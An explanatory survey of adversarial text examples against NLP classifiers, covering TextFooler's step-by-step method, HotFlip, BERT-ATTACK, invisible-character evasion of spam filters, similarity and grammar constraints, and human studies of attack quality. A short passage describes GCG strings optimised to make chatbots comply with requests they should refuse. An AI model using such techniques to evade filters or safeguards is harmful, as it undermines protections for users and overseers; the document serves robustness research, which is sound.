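# Adversarial text examples: their quality, their transfer between models, and their use in adversarial training

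## What an adversarial text example is and how one is made

An adversarial text example is text that someone has altered so that a language model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer hasn't changed. For example, suppose a model labels a film review positive, and someone puts two new words into it. The review still praises the film, but the model now labels it negative. Researchers make such examples to measure how easily a model fails. Spammers can use them to get past filters, and developers add them to training data to try to make models harder to fool.

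Adversarial examples are older than today's language models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists two 2004 papers on evading spam filters among the early cases. The term "adversarial example" came from Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Research on attacking neural networks that process text began in 2017, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang targeted systems that answer questions about a passage.

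### The definition

Most of the vocabulary comes from work on classifiers, models that give a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative. Write $F$ for the classifier, $X$ for the original text and $X_{\text{adv}}$ for the altered one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, put two conditions on an adversarial example:

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

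Here $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest score the attacker will accept. The classifier must also classify $X$ correctly before the attack, since there is no point in attacking an input it already gets wrong.

The formula leaves out the most important condition, that the true label stays the same. Jin and colleagues say that people should give the altered text the same label as before, and should also find that it means the same and reads naturally. $\mathrm{Sim}$ substitutes for these human judgments because a program can compute it thousands of times during an attack.

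A changed text can be similar to the original and still have a different correct label. In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues point out that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" replaces only one word, but the model should change its answer. Even an edit that preserves meaning can change the correct label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues imagine this happening when "why" is replaced with "wherefore" in a text given to a classifier that sorts Modern from Early Modern English.

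Morris and colleagues therefore describe an attack more generally, as a search for an alteration that achieves a goal and satisfies a set of constraints. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The constraints depend on who is attacking and why. A student trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs grammatical prose. People who swap pirated PDFs don't mind that someone has tampered with the file, as long as the content survives.

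### Why text differs from images

An attacker can change every pixel value in an image by an amount too small to see, but text can't be altered this way. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up an embedding for each, a long list of numbers that can vary continuously. Because the vocabulary is discrete, nudging the embedding of "good" in whatever direction raises the model's error usually produces an embedding that matches no word. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) centres on this difficulty.

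So the attacker has to try whole substitutions, and there are too many combinations to try them all. A review of 215 words with 50 possible replacements for each word has more than $10^{360}$ versions. Practical attacks therefore use heuristics to search only a small fraction of them.

Readers can also see the change, because two different strings of text are never quite indistinguishable. Attacks therefore aim for similarity instead. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page from TextAttack, an open-source library of published attacks, sorts attacks by the kind of similarity they aim for. Some produce text that looks nearly the same as the original, with a typo or two, and others produce text that means nearly the same.

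The one real exception is *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), which changed a text's encoding without changing how it looks on screen, by inserting invisible characters or replacing Latin letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets. This is practical outside the laboratory. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested it by sending such messages from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone, ten for each kind of change, over ordinary SMS and its successor RCS. The invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact and displayed correctly on both phones. A related method, which uses control characters to reverse the display order, failed because the messaging app corrupted the characters before sending.

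### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much access they assume. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error would respond to a small change in each input number. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in text and see the output. NIST separates black-box attacks that return confidence scores from the harder case where the attacker sees only the final label. Gray-box attacks lie in between, and the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. An attacker with little or no access to the target can also build examples against another model and hope they fool the target too.

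### TextFooler, step by step

Most later work compares its results with those of TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019. TextFooler is a black-box attack that needs confidence scores.

It begins by finding the words that matter. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label $Y$ falls:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

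where $F_Y$ is the confidence in $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$. If the deletion alone flips the prediction, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. TextFooler then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list and works through the rest, most important first.

For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 of the nearest neighbours from a table of word embeddings, measured by cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The paper sets the minimum at 0.7. Ordinary embeddings tend to put "good" close to "bad" because the two words appear in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses embeddings that Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

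A candidate must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces, and the sentence with the candidate must stay close to the sentence without it. TextFooler measures this closeness with a second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each sentence into a single vector. It then queries the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any of them flips the prediction, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

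Take the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", with invented scores throughout. The classifier is 0.90 confident that it is positive. Deleting the words one at a time gives:

| Word deleted | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| acting | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| plot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| thin | 0.96 | −0.06 |

Deleting "superb" flips the prediction, so its score counts both the fall of 0.55 in "positive" and the matching rise in "negative". Its neighbours above 0.7 are "excellent", "magnificent", "wonderful", "grand" and "superbly". The part-of-speech filter removes "superbly", and suppose the sentence check removes "grand". Confidence in "positive" is then 0.88 with "excellent", 0.61 with "magnificent" and 0.86 with "wonderful". None of these is below 0.5, so the attack keeps "magnificent" and moves on to "acting", which has two neighbours. The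 part-of-speech filter removes "behaving" because it is a verb. "Performance" lowers the confidence to 0.44, so the attack ends with the model classifying "The plot is thin but the performance is magnificent" as negative. The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions (stop words included) and four for the candidates.

One published example starts with a complaint about characters in "contrived situations" who are "totally" estranged from reality. Changing those words to "engineered circumstances" and "fully" changes the classifier's label from negative to positive. In worse examples, the replacement word doesn't fit the sentence. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is a neighbour of "show" in a different sense.

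### What the attack achieved

Two easily confused figures usually describe an attack's outcome, the attack success rate and the after-attack accuracy. In an example from TextAttack's documentation, the model misclassified 43 of 200 film reviews before any attack. The attack succeeded on 128 of the remaining 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The model still classified 29 of the 200 reviews correctly, an after-attack accuracy of 14.5%.

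Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test examples from each of several datasets. Their best-known result is against BERT, then among the strongest language models, fine-tuned to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, which means it succeeded on about 85% of the reviews BERT had classified correctly. It changed 6.1% of the words, roughly 13 in a review of average length, and needed 1,134 queries to the model per review. The accuracy of an older recurrent network fell from 89.8% to 0.3%.

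Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. On a set of single-sentence reviews, the full attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues instead changed the same number of words chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

These numbers are of historical interest, and they need a caveat about the settings. The developers of TextAttack found that the released code accepts word neighbours with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, although the paper sets the minimum at 0.7. The code also omits a division by $\pi$ in the sentence check, which makes that check much stricter than its nominal threshold. When Morris and colleagues raised the thresholds to match what human readers accept as the same meaning, and added a grammar checker, the success rate on IMDB fell from 85.0% to 13.9%.

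TextFooler is still in use. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) uses it to attack large language models that review scientific papers. On one task in *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions, TextFooler has a higher raw success rate than a typo-based attack but does substantially worse when examples must keep their label.

### Other ways to alter a text

Character edits are the simplest alternative. HotFlip, the white-box attack of Ebrahimi and colleagues, picks them by gradient. For a swap of character $a$ for character $b$ at some position, it estimates the change in the model's error $J$ as

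$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

and a single forward and backward pass through the network yields this estimate for every possible swap at once. In one news item about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech". A reader mentally corrects the typo. Whole words proved much harder: with strict limits on meaning and at most two swaps, HotFlip found adversarial examples for only 2% of the reviews it tried.

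TextFooler takes a word's neighbours from a fixed table, regardless of the surrounding sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead gets replacements from BERT, which was originally trained to fill in masked words. The old word stays visible while BERT makes its suggestions, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. The attack reduced the IMDB classifier's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of words, and it used 454 queries, less than half as many as TextFooler. BERT suggests antonyms as readily as synonyms, since both can fit the context, so Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms for sentiment tasks.

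Some attacks rewrite the whole sentence. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) lists paraphrasing and back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) among the sentence-level methods. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning but may share few words with the original, so the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

Other attacks leave the original words alone and add new ones. These matter most for models that score texts. Retrievers and rerankers score passages to find and order them for a search query, and reward models score a chatbot's answers during its training. Because these models output scores instead of labels, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, adapt the definition so that an attack succeeds when an irrelevant or rejected text outscores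 a relevant or preferred one. One of their attacks pastes the search query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage then ranks first.

Generative models brought another kind of adversarial example, a string of tokens that a program optimises until the model complies with a request it should refuse. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Tamber and colleagues place it in the same family as HotFlip because both use gradients to propose token swaps. These strings fit the definition less well. Adding the string doesn't change the correct response, which is still a refusal, but the string need not resemble natural language, and open-ended output makes it harder to say exactly when an attack has succeeded.

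All these methods produce a text and a wrong output, but they don't establish whether the text keeps its original meaning and label, whether it fools models other than the one it was made for, or whether training on it makes a model more robust. The answers depend on one another. For example, if the changes to a positive review have actually made it negative, any competent classifier will label it negative, and the attack will seem to transfer to every model. Training a model on that review with its old label would then teach it a mistake.

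## Measuring meaning, grammar and fluency automatically

Attackers use similarity scores, grammar checkers and other language models to judge automatically whether an altered text is still a fair test. These tools also make mistakes, and a search through thousands of candidates tends to find those mistakes.

### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues sort the conditions that attacks impose into four kinds. They show how each can fail, using the opening line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

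| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The changes add no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Most of the characters or words stay the same | Shall i conpp\$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text doesn't look altered | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

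Non-suspicion depends on the setting. "Gonna" stands out in a Shakespeare sonnet because he never used the word, but nobody would notice it in a text message. An attack needn't meet all four conditions, since one that relies on typos fails the grammar condition and one that paraphrases fails the overlap condition.

None of the four constraints requires the correct label to stay the same. Most attacks rely on the semantics constraint for this, although the "wherefore" example showed that it does not guarantee it. A change in meaning can also leave the correct label unchanged. "Winter's day" alters Shakespeare's comparison, but a classifier that sorts Early Modern from Modern English should still give the same label. Changing "comedy" to "drama" in a glowing film review leaves the review positive, so the edited review is still a valid test of a sentiment classifier, but not of a system that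 answers questions about the film's genre.

### Comparing words

The cheapest check on meaning is the one TextFooler applies to each swap, a minimum cosine between the two words' vectors $u$ and $v$ in a table of word embeddings:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The vectors usually have length 1, so $\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, and the threshold therefore limits the distance between them. A minimum cosine of 0.5 allows a distance of up to 1, and a minimum of 0.9 allows up to about 0.45.

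But the table has only one vector per word, whatever the word means in a given sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, use the example "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a database that groups synonyms by sense, lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. "Urge" and "advocate" don't fit this sentence.

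Chiang and Lee first looked at PWWS, a 2019 attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet but ignores which sense of a word is meant. PWWS had replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 news stories. Only about 20% of the new words were synonyms in the right sense, while about 75% were synonyms in a wrong sense and most of the rest were other forms of the original word.

The embedding table that TextFooler uses offers few synonyms. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of an attacked word, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. The other 27 or so were none of these. BERT's top 30 suggestions for a masked word contained on average 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms.

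A good filter could still pick the valid substitutes out of a poor list of candidates, so Chiang and Lee tested whether the cosine separates right-sense synonyms from other substitutes. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for a random one. The cosine scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms in a wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, worse than chance. "Recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than "commend" is, so a higher threshold removes real synonyms and keeps ungrammatical substitutes.

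These counts may somewhat overstate the problem. Chiang and Lee used a program to decide which sense each word had, and they didn't ask people to check the substitutes that WordNet doesn't list. Their main dataset also labels news stories by topic, and a football story is still about sport when its wording is garbled. The share of altered stories whose correct label changed is therefore probably much smaller than the share of bad synonyms.

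### Comparing whole sentences

A sentence encoder takes context into account. It turns the original and altered texts into vectors, and the attack computes the cosine between them. This works fairly well on ordinary sentence pairs. Morris and colleagues cite a standard benchmark on which the Universal Sentence Encoder's scores correlate at 0.782 with human similarity ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A version of BERT trained for the purpose reaches 0.865.

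Altered texts are harder, because they share nearly all their words with the originals. A simplified encoder shows what goes wrong. Suppose it just averages the word vectors, which all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Swap one of the $n$ words for a new word whose cosine with the old one is $c$, and which is at right angles to the rest. The similarity between the two texts is then

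$$\frac{n - 1 + c}{n}$$

Changing "good" to "bad" in a 20-word review, with $c = 0$, reverses the review's meaning but still gives a similarity of 0.95. Replacing "good" with a decent synonym in the three-word review "A good film", with $c = 0.5$, gives a similarity of only 0.83. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore accept the reversal and reject the synonym. Each word makes up a larger share of the total in a shorter text, so a harmless swap in a short text can lower the similarity more than a disastrous swap in a long one.

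Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news stories and used the Universal Sentence Encoder to score how similar the results were to the originals. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Even random common words kept the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more, and attacks often set their similarity threshold at about 0.85 or lower.

TextFooler reduces the effect of length by encoding only the 15 words around each swap. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) points out that this has a drawback, because the encoder was trained on complete texts.

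Morris's main argument is that an attack that uses a model as its filter can fool either the classifier or the filter. In one of his examples, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence is "Two bearded men sit side by side." The attack changes the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly changes its answer from "follows" to "contradicts". But the encoder used as the filter gives the two versions a similarity of 0.93, so the attack would record a success. Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example because the encoder is the model that failed.

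Morris tested how easily encoders miss changes in meaning by swapping at least three words per text for antonyms and checking whether the similarity stayed above the threshold. He compared the Universal Sentence Encoder with BERTScore, which matches two texts token by token using context-dependent vectors. BERTScore was slightly better at identifying true paraphrases in a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. However, it was worse at filtering attacks on all nine classifiers he tried. The two results can differ because an attack keeps searching until it finds a pair that the filter gets wrong, while a benchmark is a fixed set of pairs.

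At any threshold, ordinary attacks succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on the encoder. Morris takes this as a sign that most adversarial examples are genuine. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because his ordinary attack took synonyms from WordNet without checking that they matched the sense of the original word.

### Counting shared characters and words

The overlap between two texts is easy to compute. One measure, edit distance or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. It suits attacks that use typos, but it does not measure meaning. For example, "The film is now funny" and "The film is not funny" are one edit apart.

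Other overlap scores come from machine translation, where researchers use them to compare a program's translation with a human one. BLEU counts the word sequences that two texts share and penalises short outputs, so a synonym earns nothing. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and for words with the same stem, but it needs dictionaries for each language. The third, chrF, counts shared sequences of characters. If $P$ is the share of the altered text's sequences that also occur in the original, and $R$ is the share of the original's sequences that survive, then

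$$\mathrm{chrF}_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Researchers usually set $\beta$ to 2, which gives more weight to $R$. For simplicity, this example counts only three-letter sequences, of which "recommend" has seven. "Recommends" keeps all seven and adds one, for a score of 0.97. "Commend" keeps five and scores 0.76, and "praise" scores 0. Like the word cosine, chrF gives a higher score to another form of the same word than to a real synonym.

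*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared three automatic metrics with human judgment. French speakers rated how well 900 altered sentences kept their meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5. Their ratings correlated best with chrF (0.586), followed by METEOR (0.440) and BLEU (0.415). None of these correlations is high, and for sentences altered by swapping letters, chrF's was only 0.383.

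Sentence length also affects the score. Michel and colleagues give the example of "C'était en Juillet 1969", which scores 54 out of 100 after two typos, though any French reader would still understand it. A longer sentence with three typos scores 81.

Michel and colleagues attacked translation systems, so they also had to measure the damage to the output. They added the similarity between the original and altered inputs to the relative fall in the translation's quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted an attack as successful if the sum was above 1. An attack therefore fails if it damages the source sentence as much as the translation.

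### Checking grammar and fluency

The usual grammar checker is LanguageTool, an open-source proofreader with thousands of hand-written rules for English. When Morris and colleagues ran it on altered reviews, it flagged more errors than in the originals for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of those from GeneticAttack, a 2018 attack that evolves a population of altered texts. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", appeared 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

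LanguageTool misses many grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which it found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to wrong forms. LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per sentence. This matters because wrong verb forms are the kind of error that a strict cosine-similarity threshold lets through.

Perplexity measures fluency by how well a language model predicts each word from the words before it. For a text of $N$ words,

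$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. Some attacks apply the same idea to single word swaps. Morris used GPT-2 to reject any new word whose log-probability was at least 2 below the old word's, making it at least about seven times less likely. "Two women are standing down" passed this check because it is good English.

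A text with low perplexity may not read as if a person wrote it. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), human-written texts had an average perplexity of 15.02 and machine-written paraphrases 9.28. People choose less predictable words than language models do, so an attack that minimizes perplexity will produce text that looks more machine-written.

### Fitting the thresholds to human judgment

All of these scores need a threshold, and for years attackers picked their own. Morris and colleagues based theirs on human judgments. Earlier surveys had asked how "similar" two texts were. This favored attacks that swap a few words, because people tend to call two sentences similar if only a few words differ, even when the meaning has changed. Morris and colleagues instead asked people whether they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree)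 to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4.

Neither attack came close, with average ratings of 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. Ten crowdworkers rated each of 100 successful examples per attack and dataset. They often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

Morris and colleagues also asked people to tell real film reviews from altered ones. People were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but the reviews were only about 20 words long. *Breaking the Reviewer* reports that readers did no better than chance when BERT-ATTACK had altered a full research paper, and that they found the altered paragraph only 8% of the time.

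To set the word threshold, Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9, then used it to generate examples at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and repeated the survey. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the examples preserved the meaning. That threshold is for a BERT-based encoder, so it can't be applied directly to the Universal Sentence Encoder.

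TFAdjusted is TextFooler with these two thresholds and LanguageTool added. Its success rate against BERT was below 20% on every dataset:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Success, TFAdjusted without word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
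| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the success rate. Removing the sentence encoder instead of the word threshold raised the rate to between 23% and 45%, and removing the grammar checker hardly changed it.

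Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to current synonym attacks once low-quality examples are excluded. This is a fair conclusion about current attacks, but the low success rates don't show that valid adversarial examples are rare. A threshold of 0.9 also rejects many real synonyms, and a different kind of attack, such as a careful paraphrase, could find examples that no sequence of single-word swaps would reach. Some of the examples that pass the filters are also bad. LanguageTool detects no grammatical errors in TFAdjusted's examples, but this is to be expected because TFAdjusted uses LanguageTool to filter them. Chiang and Lee looked at the examples and found that many of the swaps were ungrammatical changes of verb form.

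### Comparing attacks with different constraints

An attack's success rate depends on its constraints as well as its search method, and published comparisons often don't separate their effects. Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than the original GeneticAttack paper did for its attack. But TextFooler accepted word pairs with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack's threshold was 0.75.

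Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on short film reviews under the same constraints. With TextFooler's loose constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%. With TFAdjusted's strict constraints, the rates fell to 12.0% and 10.6%. GeneticAttack's search was therefore better by a few percentage points, while the choice of constraints changed the success rate by about 80 points. GeneticAttack's search also needed far more queries, with 3,226 per review under the loose constraints compared with TextFooler's 77.

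A new attack may therefore have a higher success rate just because its constraints are looser. To show that its search is better, researchers have to hold the constraints and the query budget fixed. Even then, a shared threshold can be too loose for all the attacks, which is why TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Constraints* recommends thresholds based on human evaluation.

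### Language models as writers and judges

Large language models can avoid some of the cruder mistakes. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) uses a language model to supply the substitute words, and both human raters and GPT-4 judged the results better than those of older attacks. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses several models together to write text that fools other language models acting as classifiers.

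Researchers now also use language models to judge adversarial texts. *SentAttack* (2026), an attack on search models, uses a GPT model to rate fluency from 1 to 5, with instructions to ignore meaning. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to assess both meaning and fluency. In that assessment, the older HQA-Attack has a fluency rate of 13% on one dataset and 50% on another.

How far such a judge agrees with people is usually given as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

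$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two judges agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If each judge answers "same meaning" 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance, so actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.69.

The best recent figures come from *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026). A small Gemini model judged whether altered inputs meant the same as the originals, and two people judged 150 of the same examples. The model's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other. The two people's kappa was 0.634, so the model agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024) reports a similar result for grading generated text. The highest agreement between any two annotators was 77%,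 and the model judges came close to that.

Agreement on a random sample can overstate how reliable a judge is on adversarial examples, because an attack doesn't pick its examples at random. An attack that tries many candidates and keeps whichever one the judge accepts will collect the judge's mistakes, as it would with a sentence encoder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents the same problem in judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. For attacks that sample many answers, a single "harmful" verdict was weak evidence that the attack had worked.

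Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) report the largest test of automatic filtering in *TaeBench*. They ran 25 attacks on toxic-comment detectors and collected 936,742 altered texts that the detectors failed to flag. Some were no longer toxic. For example, one attack changed "incompetent idiots running Seattle" to "capable geeks running Seattle". Zhu and colleagues removed the bad examples in stages, and after each stage people checked a random 200 of the remaining texts.

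| Stage | Texts left | Still toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar checker | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness classifier | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Toxicity judges | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The grammar checker removed 50,000 texts without making the rest more natural. The last stage kept a text only if it was classified as toxic by both Mistral 7B, a small language model with an accuracy of 76%, and a classifier trained on human labels. This stage halved the share of invalid texts, from 12% to 6%, but the percentages imply that about three quarters of the 137,000 texts it removed were still toxic and therefore valid examples.

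## What human readers make of adversarial texts

Asking people is slower than running a filter, but only readers can settle whether an altered text keeps its original label and meaning and passes as ordinary writing. Published results vary widely, partly because the studies asked readers different questions about very different texts.

### TextFooler's own check

When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they had people judge 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered sentence pairs, with two native English speakers doing each task. The judges gave the altered reviews the same sentiment as the originals 92% of the time, and the altered sentence pairs the same relation 85% of the time. They also marked each altered text as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the averages were 0.91 for reviews and 0.86 for sentence pairs. Grammar ratings fell slightly,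 from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5 for reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 for sentence pairs.

Small shifts in meaning matter more with sentence pairs because they can change the correct answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the first sentence describes a kid running in a red hat. "A kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" doesn't.

Later studies were less favourable, only partly because of the small panel. With 100 texts, a figure of 92% could easily be five points too high or too low. The wording of the question matters more. When Morris and colleagues asked whether the meaning was preserved instead of how similar the texts were, TextFooler's examples fell well short of their standard. Later studies also covered attacks that change the label far more often than TextFooler does. Later work has mostly supported TextFooler's label figure, but not its figures for meaning and naturalness.

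Studies of adversarial text usually use few human evaluators. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists 15 earlier papers that introduced attacks. Three used no human evaluators, and eight used between two and six. Recent papers still use small panels. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used four evaluators, and *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), which presents an attack on systems that look up documents before answering, used three. The 90% "natural" rating it reports for factual questions comes from 46 of 51 judgments, made on 17 examples.

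### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind. They used nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers for IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews, and kept only texts of up to 50 words. They recruited 178 participants through LinkedIn and university networks and the rest through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site.

Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same text. They labelled each text positive or negative, rated its clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts, learned how many words had changed, and tried to identify those words. Finally, they compared these four texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

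| Attack | Readers gave the expected label | Readers flagged as computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA (a faster GeneticAttack) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
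| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

BAE and CLARE, like BERT-ATTACK, choose replacement words with a model that fills in masked words. Readers find texts from BAE and CLARE less suspicious than average, but the labels they give these texts match the original labels least often, at a rate close to the 50% that guessing would give. This would be expected if the new words fit the sentence but change its meaning.

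Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers gave an unexpected label to 28.14% of the altered texts, and concluded that the attacks had changed how people understood them. This overstates the attacks' effect, because readers also gave an unexpected label to 11.22% of the original texts. Some reviews are hard to read as positive or negative, and some participants make mistakes. Subtracting the 11.22% leaves about 17 percentage points that the attacks could have caused.

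Subtraction slightly understates the damage if the attacks reversed the sentiment, since a reader who misreads a reversed text gives the expected label by accident. Let $e$ be the readers' error rate on originals, $m$ the share of unexpected labels on altered texts and $v$ the share of texts whose sentiment really reversed. If readers make mistakes equally often on every text, then

$$m = (1-v)\,e + v\,(1-e), \qquad v = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

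With $m = 0.2814$ and $e = 0.1122$, $v$ is about 22%. It is under 4% for TextFooler alone and about 43% for BAE and CLARE.

But an attack can also muddle a text so much that readers guess. Guesses are right half the time, so guessing would explain the whole gap only if about 44% of the altered texts were this muddled. The questionnaire had no "can't tell" option, so we can't distinguish reversed texts from muddled ones by the labels alone.

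### What makes readers suspicious

Readers flagged 60.33% of the altered texts as computer-altered, nearly three times the rate for originals. In the texts they flagged, they found 45.28% of the changed words. When they knew how many words had changed, they found 52.38%.

Readers were much more suspicious of altered texts that they found unclear. They flagged 86.8% of those they rated "not clear", compared with 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

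Readers found texts with more changed words more suspicious, less clear and further from the original meaning. The number of changes had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the expected label, or on the share of changed words they found. A short positive review may be awkward but still positive after ten clumsy synonym swaps, though a single badly chosen word can reverse its meaning.

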